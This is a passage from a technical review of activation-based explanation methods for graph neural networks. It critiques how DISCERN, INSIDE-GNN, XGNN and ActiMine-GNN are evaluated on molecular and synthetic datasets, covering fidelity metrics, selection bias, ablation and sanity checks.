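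The limit of six atoms is severe. A benzene ring with a nitro group attached has nine atoms even without hydrogens, all within reach of a third-layer unit at the carbon bonded to the nitro group. DISCERN can return the ring or the nitro group, but not both together, even if the rule requires both. The limit does keep the search fast, at 20 to 50 seconds per rule.

### How close the graphs come

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compare DISCERN to mined subgraphs, random graphs and XGNN++, their adaptation of XGNN to rules. The table gives the average distance between a rule and the activations of its graph, with the conference value first and the journal value second.

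| Graphs | AIDS | BBBP | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.60 / 4.12 | 4.37 / 4.34 | 4.13 / 4.63 |
| Mined subgraphs | 3.69 / 3.62 | 3.82 / 3.47 | 4.17 / 3.90 |
| XGNN++, cosine | 4.13 / 4.04 | 4.42 / 4.26 | 4.57 / 4.61 |
| XGNN++, cross-entropy | 4.06 / 3.97 | 4.25 / 4.15 | 4.48 / 4.46 |
| DISCERN, cosine | 3.12 / 3.18 | 3.08 / 3.15 | 3.39 / 3.47 |
| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 3.29 / 3.47 | 3.32 / 3.45 | 3.68 / 3.76 |

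DISCERN comes closest on all three datasets in both versions. The conference values for random graphs on AIDS and Mutagenicity are probably in the wrong order, since they almost exactly match the journal values when swapped.

The distances are large in absolute terms. Two lists of 20 numbers between 0 and 1 can be at most $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.47, apart. Several values in the table are higher than this, so Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues cannot have capped the activations at 1 when they calculated the distances. As with the mined subgraphs, a graph that activated no units could be closer. On Mutagenicity, its distance would be below DISCERN's average of 3.39 for any rule with up to 11 units.

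The distance also favours cosine over cross-entropy because, like cosine, it penalises units outside the rule. Neither version reports how many of the generated graphs activate every unit in their rule. The figures mark the activating atoms in a few examples, but the averages do not show how typical these examples are.

The comparison with XGNN++ is less informative than it looks, because both methods were limited to 5,000 runs of the network per rule. That is enough for DISCERN's search but very few for training a generator. If XGNN++ also uses ten rollouts after each new edge, it can add only about 450 edges during training.

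In another test, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared the generated graphs with a sample of real ego-graphs that activate the same rules. With cosine, DISCERN's average score was between 1.28 and 1.78 times that of the best real example, depending on the dataset. The search therefore works, but its results are more extreme than the molecules in which the rule is normally active, a limitation they share with synthetic images.

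The generated graphs also differ from the real ones in structure. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues measured the distance between two graphs as the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the first graph's size. On Mutagenicity, the distance to the real activating ego-graphs was 0.61 for graphs generated with cross-entropy and 0.65 for those generated with cosine. It was 0.38 for randomly chosen real ego-graphs, although part of this gap may be due to their size.

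### Three graphs for one rule

The choice of measure can change the explanation. For one rule closely tied to mutagenicity, DISCERN produced part of an amine group with cross-entropy, ammonia with relative cross-entropy, and a vinylidene group with cosine. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that all three are known to be toxic. However, only the first two contain nitrogen, so a chemist who saw just one of the three could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the rule involves nitrogen.

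For another rule, the graph generated with cross-entropy contains a hydrogen with two bonds, which is chemically impossible. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest splitting it into two hydrogens with one bond each, and expect the activations to stay similar. But the repaired graph is a different input, so this needs to be checked by running the graph through the network.

### Two comparisons with XGNN

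Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also used XGNN in its original form to generate 20 graphs of at most six atoms for each class of Mutagenicity. Only one of the 40 graphs occurs in any molecule in the dataset. For the others, the largest part shared with a real molecule covers about 60% of the graph on average. Some of the graphs, such as the five mutually bonded carbons, cannot be drawn on paper without crossing bonds, which is rare for molecules.

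The only realistic graph is a carbon bonded to two other carbons and a hydrogen. Mining also returned this graph for some rules, but it is too common to explain much about mutagenicity. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that XGNN may have found a bias of the network here.

Xuanyuan and colleagues had different problems with XGNN on IMDB-Binary. They could not generate a graph that scored above 0.8 for "romance", even after careful tuning, and for "action" the generator never got beyond a single node. XGNN may have stopped at one node because it undoes poorly rewarded steps. If the network assigns every small graph with an edge to "romance", XGNN removes each edge as soon as it adds it. The failure would then come from building the graph in small steps, and the network could still have a typical "action" graph.

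XGNN reached high scores on MUTAG, but Yuan and colleagues saw carbon rings in its graphs for the "mutagenic" class, while Xuanyuan and colleagues saw none. The two groups trained different networks, so both results may be correct. Xuanyuan and colleagues also object that the reader has to interpret a generated graph, whereas their formulas state a property and come with a score.

Wang and Shen could not reproduce XGNN's results on the artificial graphs with and without rings, and got no acceptable graphs from it on two of their own datasets. So three groups have found XGNN hard to use. All three were comparing it with their own methods, which may have affected how much effort they put into tuning XGNN.

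### What an unrealistic graph can show

Critics of XGNN treat unrealistic graphs as failed explanations, and Wang and Shen provide some support for this view. When they removed the term that keeps graphs close to the training data, the score for "mutagenic" rose considerably, but the NO₂ groups disappeared. The higher-scoring graphs were a worse guide to how the network classifies real molecules.

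An unrealistic graph can show which inputs a network assigns to a class. If the network gives an impossible molecule a probability near 1 of being mutagenic, its criterion for "mutagenic" must be broader than the chemical one. Yuan and colleagues use XGNN in this way. After finding chlorine in many of the graphs generated for "non-mutagenic", they started the generator from a chlorine atom and obtained a graph that the network classified as mutagenic. They suggest that this could expose a limitation of the network, but it may only show that chlorine lowers the score for "mutagenic" without determining the class by itself.

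Wang and Shen tested such a conclusion more thoroughly. They trained a network to recognise several coloured shapes, including a house with both diagonals drawn in its square, and its test accuracy was 99.6%. The graph generated for the house class did not contain the correct shape, yet the network gave it a probability of 1. From this graph, they guessed that the network's prediction depended only on how many neighbours of other colours each node had. They drew eight incorrect shapes that met this condition and attached each one to the same 5,000 graphs.

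The network accepted the incorrect shapes in between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs, compared with 4,990 for the correct shape. An inaccurate generated graph therefore helped the researchers find a real weakness that the test accuracy did not reveal. The experiment would have been stronger with incorrect shapes that violated the condition, because some of the errors might occur with any similar shape.

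The same procedure would work for activation rules. A researcher could guess from a generated graph which property activates a rule, add that property to real molecules and check whether the rule becomes active. It would then matter less whether the generated graph is realistic, because the evidence would come from the modified molecules. Neither paper on DISCERN reports such a test.

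## Testing whether activation-based explanations are right

Researchers have tested activation rules in two main ways. In the first, they turn a rule into a mask that selects part of the graph, then measure how the prediction changes when they delete that part or keep only that part. In the second, they train a simple model to imitate the network from the rules alone. Neither test changes the hidden units, which limits what a good score can show.

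### Deletion fidelity, retention infidelity and mask size

Let $f_y(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $y$, and let $y_i$ be the class it predicts for the intact graph $G_i$. If $m_i$ is the mask and $G_i \setminus m_i$ is the rest of the graph, the three measures over $N$ graphs are

$$\text{deletion fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_{y_i}(G_i) - f_{y_i}(G_i \setminus m_i)\right)$$

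$$\text{retention infidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_{y_i}(G_i) - f_{y_i}(m_i)\right)$$

$$\text{mask size} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|m_i|}{|G_i|}$$

Suppose a network predicts that a molecule is mutagenic with probability 0.9. The probability is 0.3 when the masked part is removed and 0.8 when only that part is kept. The deletion fidelity is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the retention infidelity is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Both measures also have a version that gives the share of graphs whose predicted class changes.

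A good mask has high deletion fidelity, low retention infidelity and a small size. Size matters because a mask that covers the whole graph has a retention infidelity of 0 but explains nothing. The size is easy to misread because Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count nodes, edges and node attributes together. Five edges of an average Mutagenicity molecule therefore give a mask size of 1.1%, although they are at least 8% of its edges.

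Papers name these measures inconsistently. Di Mauro and colleagues use "Fid+" for the effect of deletion and call it necessity, whereas *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) calls fidelity+ "sufficiency". *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces Fid+ as the effect of removing important parts, then describes it as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. A reader has to check the formula, or sometimes the code, to tell whether a paper measured necessity or sufficiency.

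### Four masks from one rule

INSIDE-GNN turns a rule into a mask in four ways:

- The node mask contains the nodes that activate the rule and all edges at those nodes.
- The ego mask contains everything within $\ell$ edges of those nodes, where $\ell$ is the rule's layer.
- The decay mask gives each node $v$ a weight of $\sum_a 1/2^{1+d(v,a)}$, where $a$ runs over the activating nodes within distance $\ell$ and $d$ is the distance. An edge gets the sum of the weights at its two ends.
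- The top-$k$ mask contains the five or ten edges with the highest decay weights.

Unit B from the three-atom chain is active only at the nitrogen. If it formed a first-layer rule by itself, the node mask would contain the nitrogen and both bonds, and deleting them would leave two separate carbons. The ego mask would be the whole chain. In the decay mask, the nitrogen would have a weight of 0.5 and each carbon 0.25, so each bond would get their sum, 0.75. If two neighbouring atoms both activate a rule, the bond between them gets at least 1.5. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues do not explain how they handle weights above 1, which would mean deleting more than the whole bond.

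Like a class activation map, the node mask can miss the cause of an activation. For example, unit A's mask marks the two carbons but not the nitrogen between them.

### The published scores

The table gives the probability versions of the measures for Mutagenicity and AIDS. PGM-Explainer is a perturbation method that fits a probabilistic model to the network's responses and marks nodes. The DISCERN rows use generated graphs as masks.

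| Method | Deletion fidelity, Mutagenicity | Retention infidelity, Mutagenicity | Mask size, Mutagenicity | Deletion fidelity, AIDS | Retention infidelity, AIDS | Mask size, AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE-GNN, node mask | 0.582 | 0.237 | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.767 | 0.103 |
| DISCERN, cosine | 0.311 | 0.214 | 0.283 | 0.025 | 0.079 | 0.235 |
| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 0.288 | 0.191 | 0.246 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.269 |
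| GNNExplainer | 0.177 | 0.140 | 0.495 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.499 |
| PGExplainer | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.485 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.453 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.260 | 0.354 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.765 | 0.145 |

INSIDE-GNN has by far the best deletion fidelity on both datasets, with smaller masks than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. But both of those methods have better (lower) retention infidelity, and the difference is very large on AIDS. On BBBP, INSIDE-GNN has a deletion fidelity of 0.362 and a retention infidelity of 0.374, compared with 0.100 and 0.099 for GNNExplainer.

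On AIDS, INSIDE-GNN's retention infidelity, measured by counting class changes, is 0.806 for every kind of mask. PGM-Explainer and the five-edge masks of PGExplainer and the gradient method also score 0.806. The other published scores imply that the network assigns about 81% of the molecules to the larger class. The network therefore seems to put almost any small fragment in the smaller class, whichever method chose it. If so, the score depends more on how the network treats fragments than on the rules.

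GNNExplainer's low infidelity needs a similar correction. Deleting one of its soft masks leaves each edge with a weight of one minus its mask weight. If most mask weights are near 0.5, deleting the mask and keeping only the mask produce nearly the same graph. That seems to have happened here, because GNNExplainer's masks have an average size of about 0.5, and its deletion fidelity and retention infidelity differ by at most 0.002 on four of the six datasets. Such close scores mainly show that the network tolerates weakened edges.

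Masks of exactly five edges avoid this problem. On Mutagenicity, INSIDE-GNN scores 0.450 for deletion, compared with 0.226 for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer is slightly better at retention, with an infidelity of 0.297 against 0.341. On AIDS, GNNExplainer's five edges have a retention infidelity of only 0.101, compared with 0.770 for INSIDE-GNN, so some small fragments preserve the prediction. Each method does best on the measure it optimises, because GNNExplainer searches for a subgraph that is enough for the original prediction and INSIDE-GNN picks its masks by deletion fidelity.

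### When the score picks the explanation

For every graph and every kind of mask, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues try the available rules and keep the one whose mask has the highest deletion fidelity. They then report the deletion fidelity of the masks they kept. They make no such selection for GNNExplainer or PGExplainer.

The advantage can be large even if the rules mean nothing. Suppose 20 rules are active in a graph, and deleting each rule's mask has a 10% chance of changing the predicted class. If these chances were independent, at least one mask would change the class in 88% of graphs. Masks from the same graph overlap, so the real advantage is probably smaller. The published results don't show how much of the lead would remain without this advantage.

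A simple test would be to fix the rule before measuring the effect of any deletion, for example by taking the highest-scoring rule that is active in the graph. Another would be to draw as many random masks of the same size as there are rules, keep the best one for each graph, and compare its score with INSIDE-GNN's.

The DISCERN results also depend on selection. For each molecule, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues consider the graphs generated for its active rules and keep the one with the best trade-off between deletion and retention. With the cosine measure, retention infidelity on AIDS falls from 0.767 to 0.079, but deletion fidelity also falls, from 0.175 to 0.025, which is lower than GNNExplainer's. They attribute the better retention to the generated graphs, but the change in the selection rule could explain much of it. They also do not explain how they place a generated graph in a molecule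 that does not contain it exactly, which they must often have to do when the graph is chemically impossible.

### Deleting 99.8% of a graph

On BA-2Motifs, INSIDE-GNN's node mask covers 99.8% of the graph on average. Keeping only the nodes it marks changes almost nothing, which explains the retention infidelity of 0 that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call excellent. Deleting those nodes leaves almost nothing, and the network puts the remnants in the ring class, so every house graph changes class and no ring graph does. Because 49.4% of the graphs start out as houses, the deletion fidelity is 0.494 in the version that counts class changes. Any method that marked the whole graph would get the same score.

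The smaller masks are more informative. The table gives the share of graphs that change class after deletion.

| Mask | Ring to house | House to ring | All graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE-GNN, five edges | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| GNNExplainer, five edges | 0.049 | 0.883 | 0.461 |
| PGExplainer, five edges | 0.423 | 0.611 | 0.516 |
| INSIDE-GNN, ten edges | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.496 |
| GNNExplainer, ten edges | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.491 |
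| PGExplainer, ten edges | 0.077 | 0.968 | 0.517 |

With five edges, INSIDE-GNN scores 0.917 and PGExplainer 0.516, but with ten edges INSIDE-GNN no longer leads. Most of its five-edge lead came from ring graphs, 83.6% of which the network reclassified as houses. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that deleting edges cannot turn a ring into a house, because a house needs an additional edge to form its triangle. These reclassifications were therefore errors by the network.

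This may show that the network's criterion for "house" is looser than the shape, or it may be an arbitrary response to damaged graphs. The masks may have caused unusual damage. The dataset table lists about 51 edges for graphs that have about half as many, so it counts each edge once in each direction, and the published mask sizes fit the same way of counting. If so, a five-edge mask covers at most two and a half real edges, too few for either shape. Deleting it can also leave an edge that carries messages in only one direction, which no graph in the training data has.

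Results on the Mutagenicity dataset raise the same doubt. Deleting INSIDE-GNN's node masks changed 89.1% of the "non-mutagenic" predictions to "mutagenic". Some of these molecules may contain groups that lower the mutagenic score, so deleting those groups should raise it. But Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that it is difficult to make a harmless molecule toxic by only removing atoms. Such a high rate probably means that the masks exploit weaknesses in the network as well as identifying the basis for its predictions. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest using measures based on adding subgraphs instead.

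### Attempts to repair the deletion test

Deletion scores have the same out-of-distribution problem as perturbation methods. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that a poor fidelity score may reflect how badly the network generalises to incomplete graphs, and that these scores can favour explanations with redundant parts. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* states that evaluations often neglect the problem.

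Di Mauro and colleagues review possible fixes. GInX-Eval retrains the network on perturbed graphs, while Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity randomise or fine-tune the evaluation. Retraining makes perturbed graphs part of the training distribution, but it also produces a different network. If the retrained network can no longer predict the class without an NO₂ group, we learn that the group carries information about the class, but we learn less about whether the original network used it.

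Even without retraining, a score depends on several choices. Di Mauro and colleagues kept GNNExplainer's edge rankings fixed and scored them with and without recomputing node degrees. The scores differed in 7 of 11 combinations of dataset and network. They also found that the result of a comparison can change if researchers record the probability instead of the class score, or delete each direction of an edge separately. Researchers should therefore not compare Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' probability scores directly with scores from other papers.

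Combining the measures into one number does not solve these problems. The characterization score, which *Quantifying Explanation Quality* attributes to Amara and colleagues, is a weighted harmonic mean of deletion fidelity and one minus retention fidelity. With equal weights and the class-change versions of both measures, INSIDE-GNN's node masks score 0.77 on Mutagenicity and GNNExplainer scores 0.36. But INSIDE-GNN's score still includes the benefit of choosing the best rule for each graph.

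Some researchers therefore prefer to compare masks with known correct answers. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations* relies mainly on agreement with human annotations where these are trustworthy. This avoids using damaged graphs, but it tests whether the explanation matches what people expect the network to use. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues object that a network may find a different pattern that separates the classes equally well. For example, Wang and Shen's network accepted many incorrect shapes as houses, so an explanation that marked the exact house would have agreed with the annotation but misled the reader about the network.

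Explanations can score well on the usual measures without explaining the model. Azzolin and colleagues construct such explanations in *GNN explanations that do not explain and how to find them* (2026), which Di Mauro and colleagues cite.

### ActiMine-GNN's scores

Raj and Mileo report a "fidelity" of 0.94 on BA-2Motifs, 0.91 on AIDS and 0.88 on BBBP. Their formula measures how often the network predicts the original class from the mask alone, so these are retention scores, and higher is better. The scores cover only test graphs in which at least one rule marks a node, and for each graph Raj and Mileo choose the kind of mask that gives the highest fidelity.

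Their "infidelity" is one minus this fidelity, so it adds no new information. It is the share of graphs whose class changes when only the mask is kept. Raj and Mileo interpret the low values as evidence that removing the mask markedly reduces the network's confidence, and so that the marked nodes are necessary, but the low values show neither. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, a mask with one of them has perfect retention, yet deleting that group doesn't change the prediction. Raj and Mileo define the graph that remains after deletion but do not use it in any of their formulas.

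They do describe one deletion, in which removing a single node from a ring changes the prediction to "house". They say this happens in 94% of the graphs where the rule applies. They also report 94% as the average retention across all the layer's rules, so it is unclear whether they measured deletion separately.

The comparison with other methods also appears to mix two definitions of sparsity. Raj and Mileo define it as the share of nodes that a mask keeps, but their values for the other methods match those of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, who define it as the share that a mask leaves out. As a result, PGExplainer's masks on BA-2Motifs appear to keep 95% of the graph, when they probably keep about 5%. If so, ActiMine-GNN's masks, which keep 18%, are larger than PGExplainer's on this dataset, not smaller.

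The two papers also give different retention scores for the other methods. Raj and Mileo report that GNNExplainer preserves the prediction for 49% of AIDS molecules and 50% of BBBP molecules. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' results imply 98.8% and 90.2%, both higher than ActiMine-GNN's scores. The two papers list identical accuracies for their networks, so the networks are unlikely to explain the difference. Different mask settings could explain it, but until someone resolves the disagreement, ActiMine-GNN's lead over GNNExplainer is not established.

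### Trees that imitate the network

In their second test, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues leave the graphs unaltered and train a decision tree to predict the network's output from the number of nodes in each graph that activate each rule. The tree's prediction matches the network's output on 98% of new graphs for BA-2Motifs and 86% for DD.

These agreement figures are inflated when most predictions belong to one class. The table's third column gives the agreement a tree would reach by always outputting the more common predicted class, calculated from the published rates of class changes. The last column gives how much of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement the actual tree closes.

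| Dataset | Tree's agreement | Always the common class | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| AIDS | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Proteins | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DD | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| BBBP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

BBBP has the weakest result once we account for its uneven classes, even though its agreement of 0.89 is the third highest. For every dataset, the rule counts still contain a good deal of information about the prediction.

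The test doesn't fully support the conclusion of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues that the rules capture the inner workings of the network well. The network computes its output from the last layer's units, so the activity of almost any large selection of those units should predict the output to some extent. Training a tree on randomly chosen groups of units would show whether the mined groups predict the output better than random ones, and training a tree on the number of atoms of each element would show whether hidden units are needed for the prediction. Raj and Mileo run a similar test with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and describe its agreement with the network as high but give no figure.

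### Active, detecting, used

Activation-based explanations can involve three different claims about a unit, and each needs its own evidence. One is that the unit is active at certain nodes. The activation matrix shows directly whether this is true for the graphs it covers.

Another claim is that the unit detects a property, such as being next to a nitrogen. This claim is about all graphs, so it has to hold for molecules not used to find the description. Unit A's accidental match with "has exactly one neighbour" would fail this test on a chain of carbons.

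The last claim is that the network uses the unit for its prediction. The other two claims can be true without this one, because a unit whose class weights are all zero has no effect on the prediction.

Mask scores do not test this last claim, because deleting an atom changes the input to every unit that receives information from it. Suppose a nitro group activates one unit that the network ignores and another that decides the class. Deleting the group turns both units off and flips the prediction, so a rule based only on the ignored unit gets a perfect score. The deletion shows that the group matters, but not which unit the network uses.

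### Switching units off

To find out whether the network uses a unit, we have to change the unit and leave the graph alone. Researchers call this ablation when they remove a unit's contribution, and activation patching when they replace its value with one from another input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a general formula for the effect of a set of units $S$ on an input $x$:

$$s_S(x) = M\left(f(x)\right) - M\left(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\right)$$

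$M$ is a number computed from the output, such as a class score, and $\tilde{h}_S$ contains the replacement values. The rest of the network runs as usual. Researchers usually replace a value with zero or its average over the training data (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

Zero ablation measures everything a unit adds to the score, while mean ablation measures only how much that contribution differs from the unit's average contribution. In the earlier example with a class weight of 2, setting unit A to zero would remove the 0.63 that it adds to the three-atom chain's score. Replacing its total on the chain with its average over the dataset would change nothing if the two happened to be equal. Zero is a natural value for a unit that is usually off, but it is unusual for a unit that is active at nearly every node, and there it may make the later layers unreliable, just as a damaged graph would.

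Testing a rule also requires choosing where to turn its units off. Turning them off only at the nodes that activate the rule comes closer to testing the rule itself than turning them off at every node, which also removes the units' activity outside the rule.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) shows how to run such tests. In a network that generates images, forcing groups of units off made trees disappear, and forcing them on at chosen places made trees appear. To test an activation rule in the same way, one could take a molecule that does not activate it, switch the rule's units on at one atom and check whether the predicted class changes.

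A good test also includes a control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used one on a network that solves Sudoku puzzles. On boards where two cells could each take only one digit, it ablated the units linked to one of the cells. Across 1,000 boards, the score for that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 on average, while the score for the other cell rose by only 0.66. The small change in the second score rules out general damage to the network as the cause of the first. For molecules, one could ablate the units of a nitro-group rule and check that the network still responds normally to an amine group in the same molecule.

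### Why removing one duplicate misleads

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that the network depends on. Suppose two units $u_1$ and $u_2$ both have the value 1 at a nitro group, and a later layer combines them into

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - u_1 - u_2)$$

The result is 1 if at least one unit is on and 0 if both are off. If we ablated each unit separately, we would see no effect either time and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use nitro groups.

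Xuanyuan and colleagues found that erasing units was a poor measure of importance in graph networks because so many units were redundant, so they measured each unit's contribution to the class scores instead. In their networks, a last-layer unit's contribution to a score is exactly how much the score falls when we set the unit to zero, so their measure is also a form of erasure. It works better with duplicates because erasing one changes the score even if the predicted class stays the same. In earlier layers, where units can combine as in the formula above, the scores can also fail to show a duplicate's contribution.

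Later parts of a network can also compensate when a unit is removed, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes in language models. A small effect from removing a unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit is unimportant, but if the effect is large and the test has a good control, there is strong evidence that the network uses the unit.

One remedy is to ablate units in groups, but *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) points out that finding the right group would mean trying every combination of units, which quickly becomes infeasible. Another option is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing a unit over all possible removal orders. In the example, each duplicate would get a value of 0.5, because removing it has an effect of 1 if the other is already gone and 0 otherwise.

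Activation rules could help here because duplicate units tend to end up in the same rule. Testing INSIDE-GNN's 60 or fewer rules against random groups of units of the same size would directly check whether the network uses the units in a rule, and it would take little time on networks this small. *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* and *ActiMine-GNN* do not report this experiment.

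### Comparison with an untrained network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network has learned nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two such checks for image networks. Researchers either gradually replace the trained weights with random ones or train a network on randomly assigned labels. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of highlighting important pixels, fails the first check because its pictures look much the same when the weights are random.

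*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the first check to a graph-based model of the Earth system, using five sets of random weights. The random models' explanations resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's, so the trained model's explanations did depend on training. However, these explanations mark important inputs and do not describe hidden units. The closest examples for hidden units are MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder for a weather model with random weights and Xuanyuan and colleagues' networks trained for a single epoch. In both cases, units or directions matched simple properties with little or no training.

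*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that some activation statistics barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights from the output downwards, so even a sound explanation can stay similar. The problem is more basic for activation rules, because first-layer activations cannot change until the first layer's own weights do. Researchers should therefore randomise all the layers at once.

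An untrained network may also put nearly every graph in the same class, leaving INSIDE-GNN without a second class to compare. A workable test would combine the untrained network's activation matrix with the trained network's predictions, then repeat the search, the descriptions and the decision trees. Some of the resulting rules would probably match chemical fragments and help to predict the class. If a tree built on these rules also agreed with the trained network on 87% of the Mutagenicity molecules, the published figure would reflect properties of the molecules rather than anything the network had learned.
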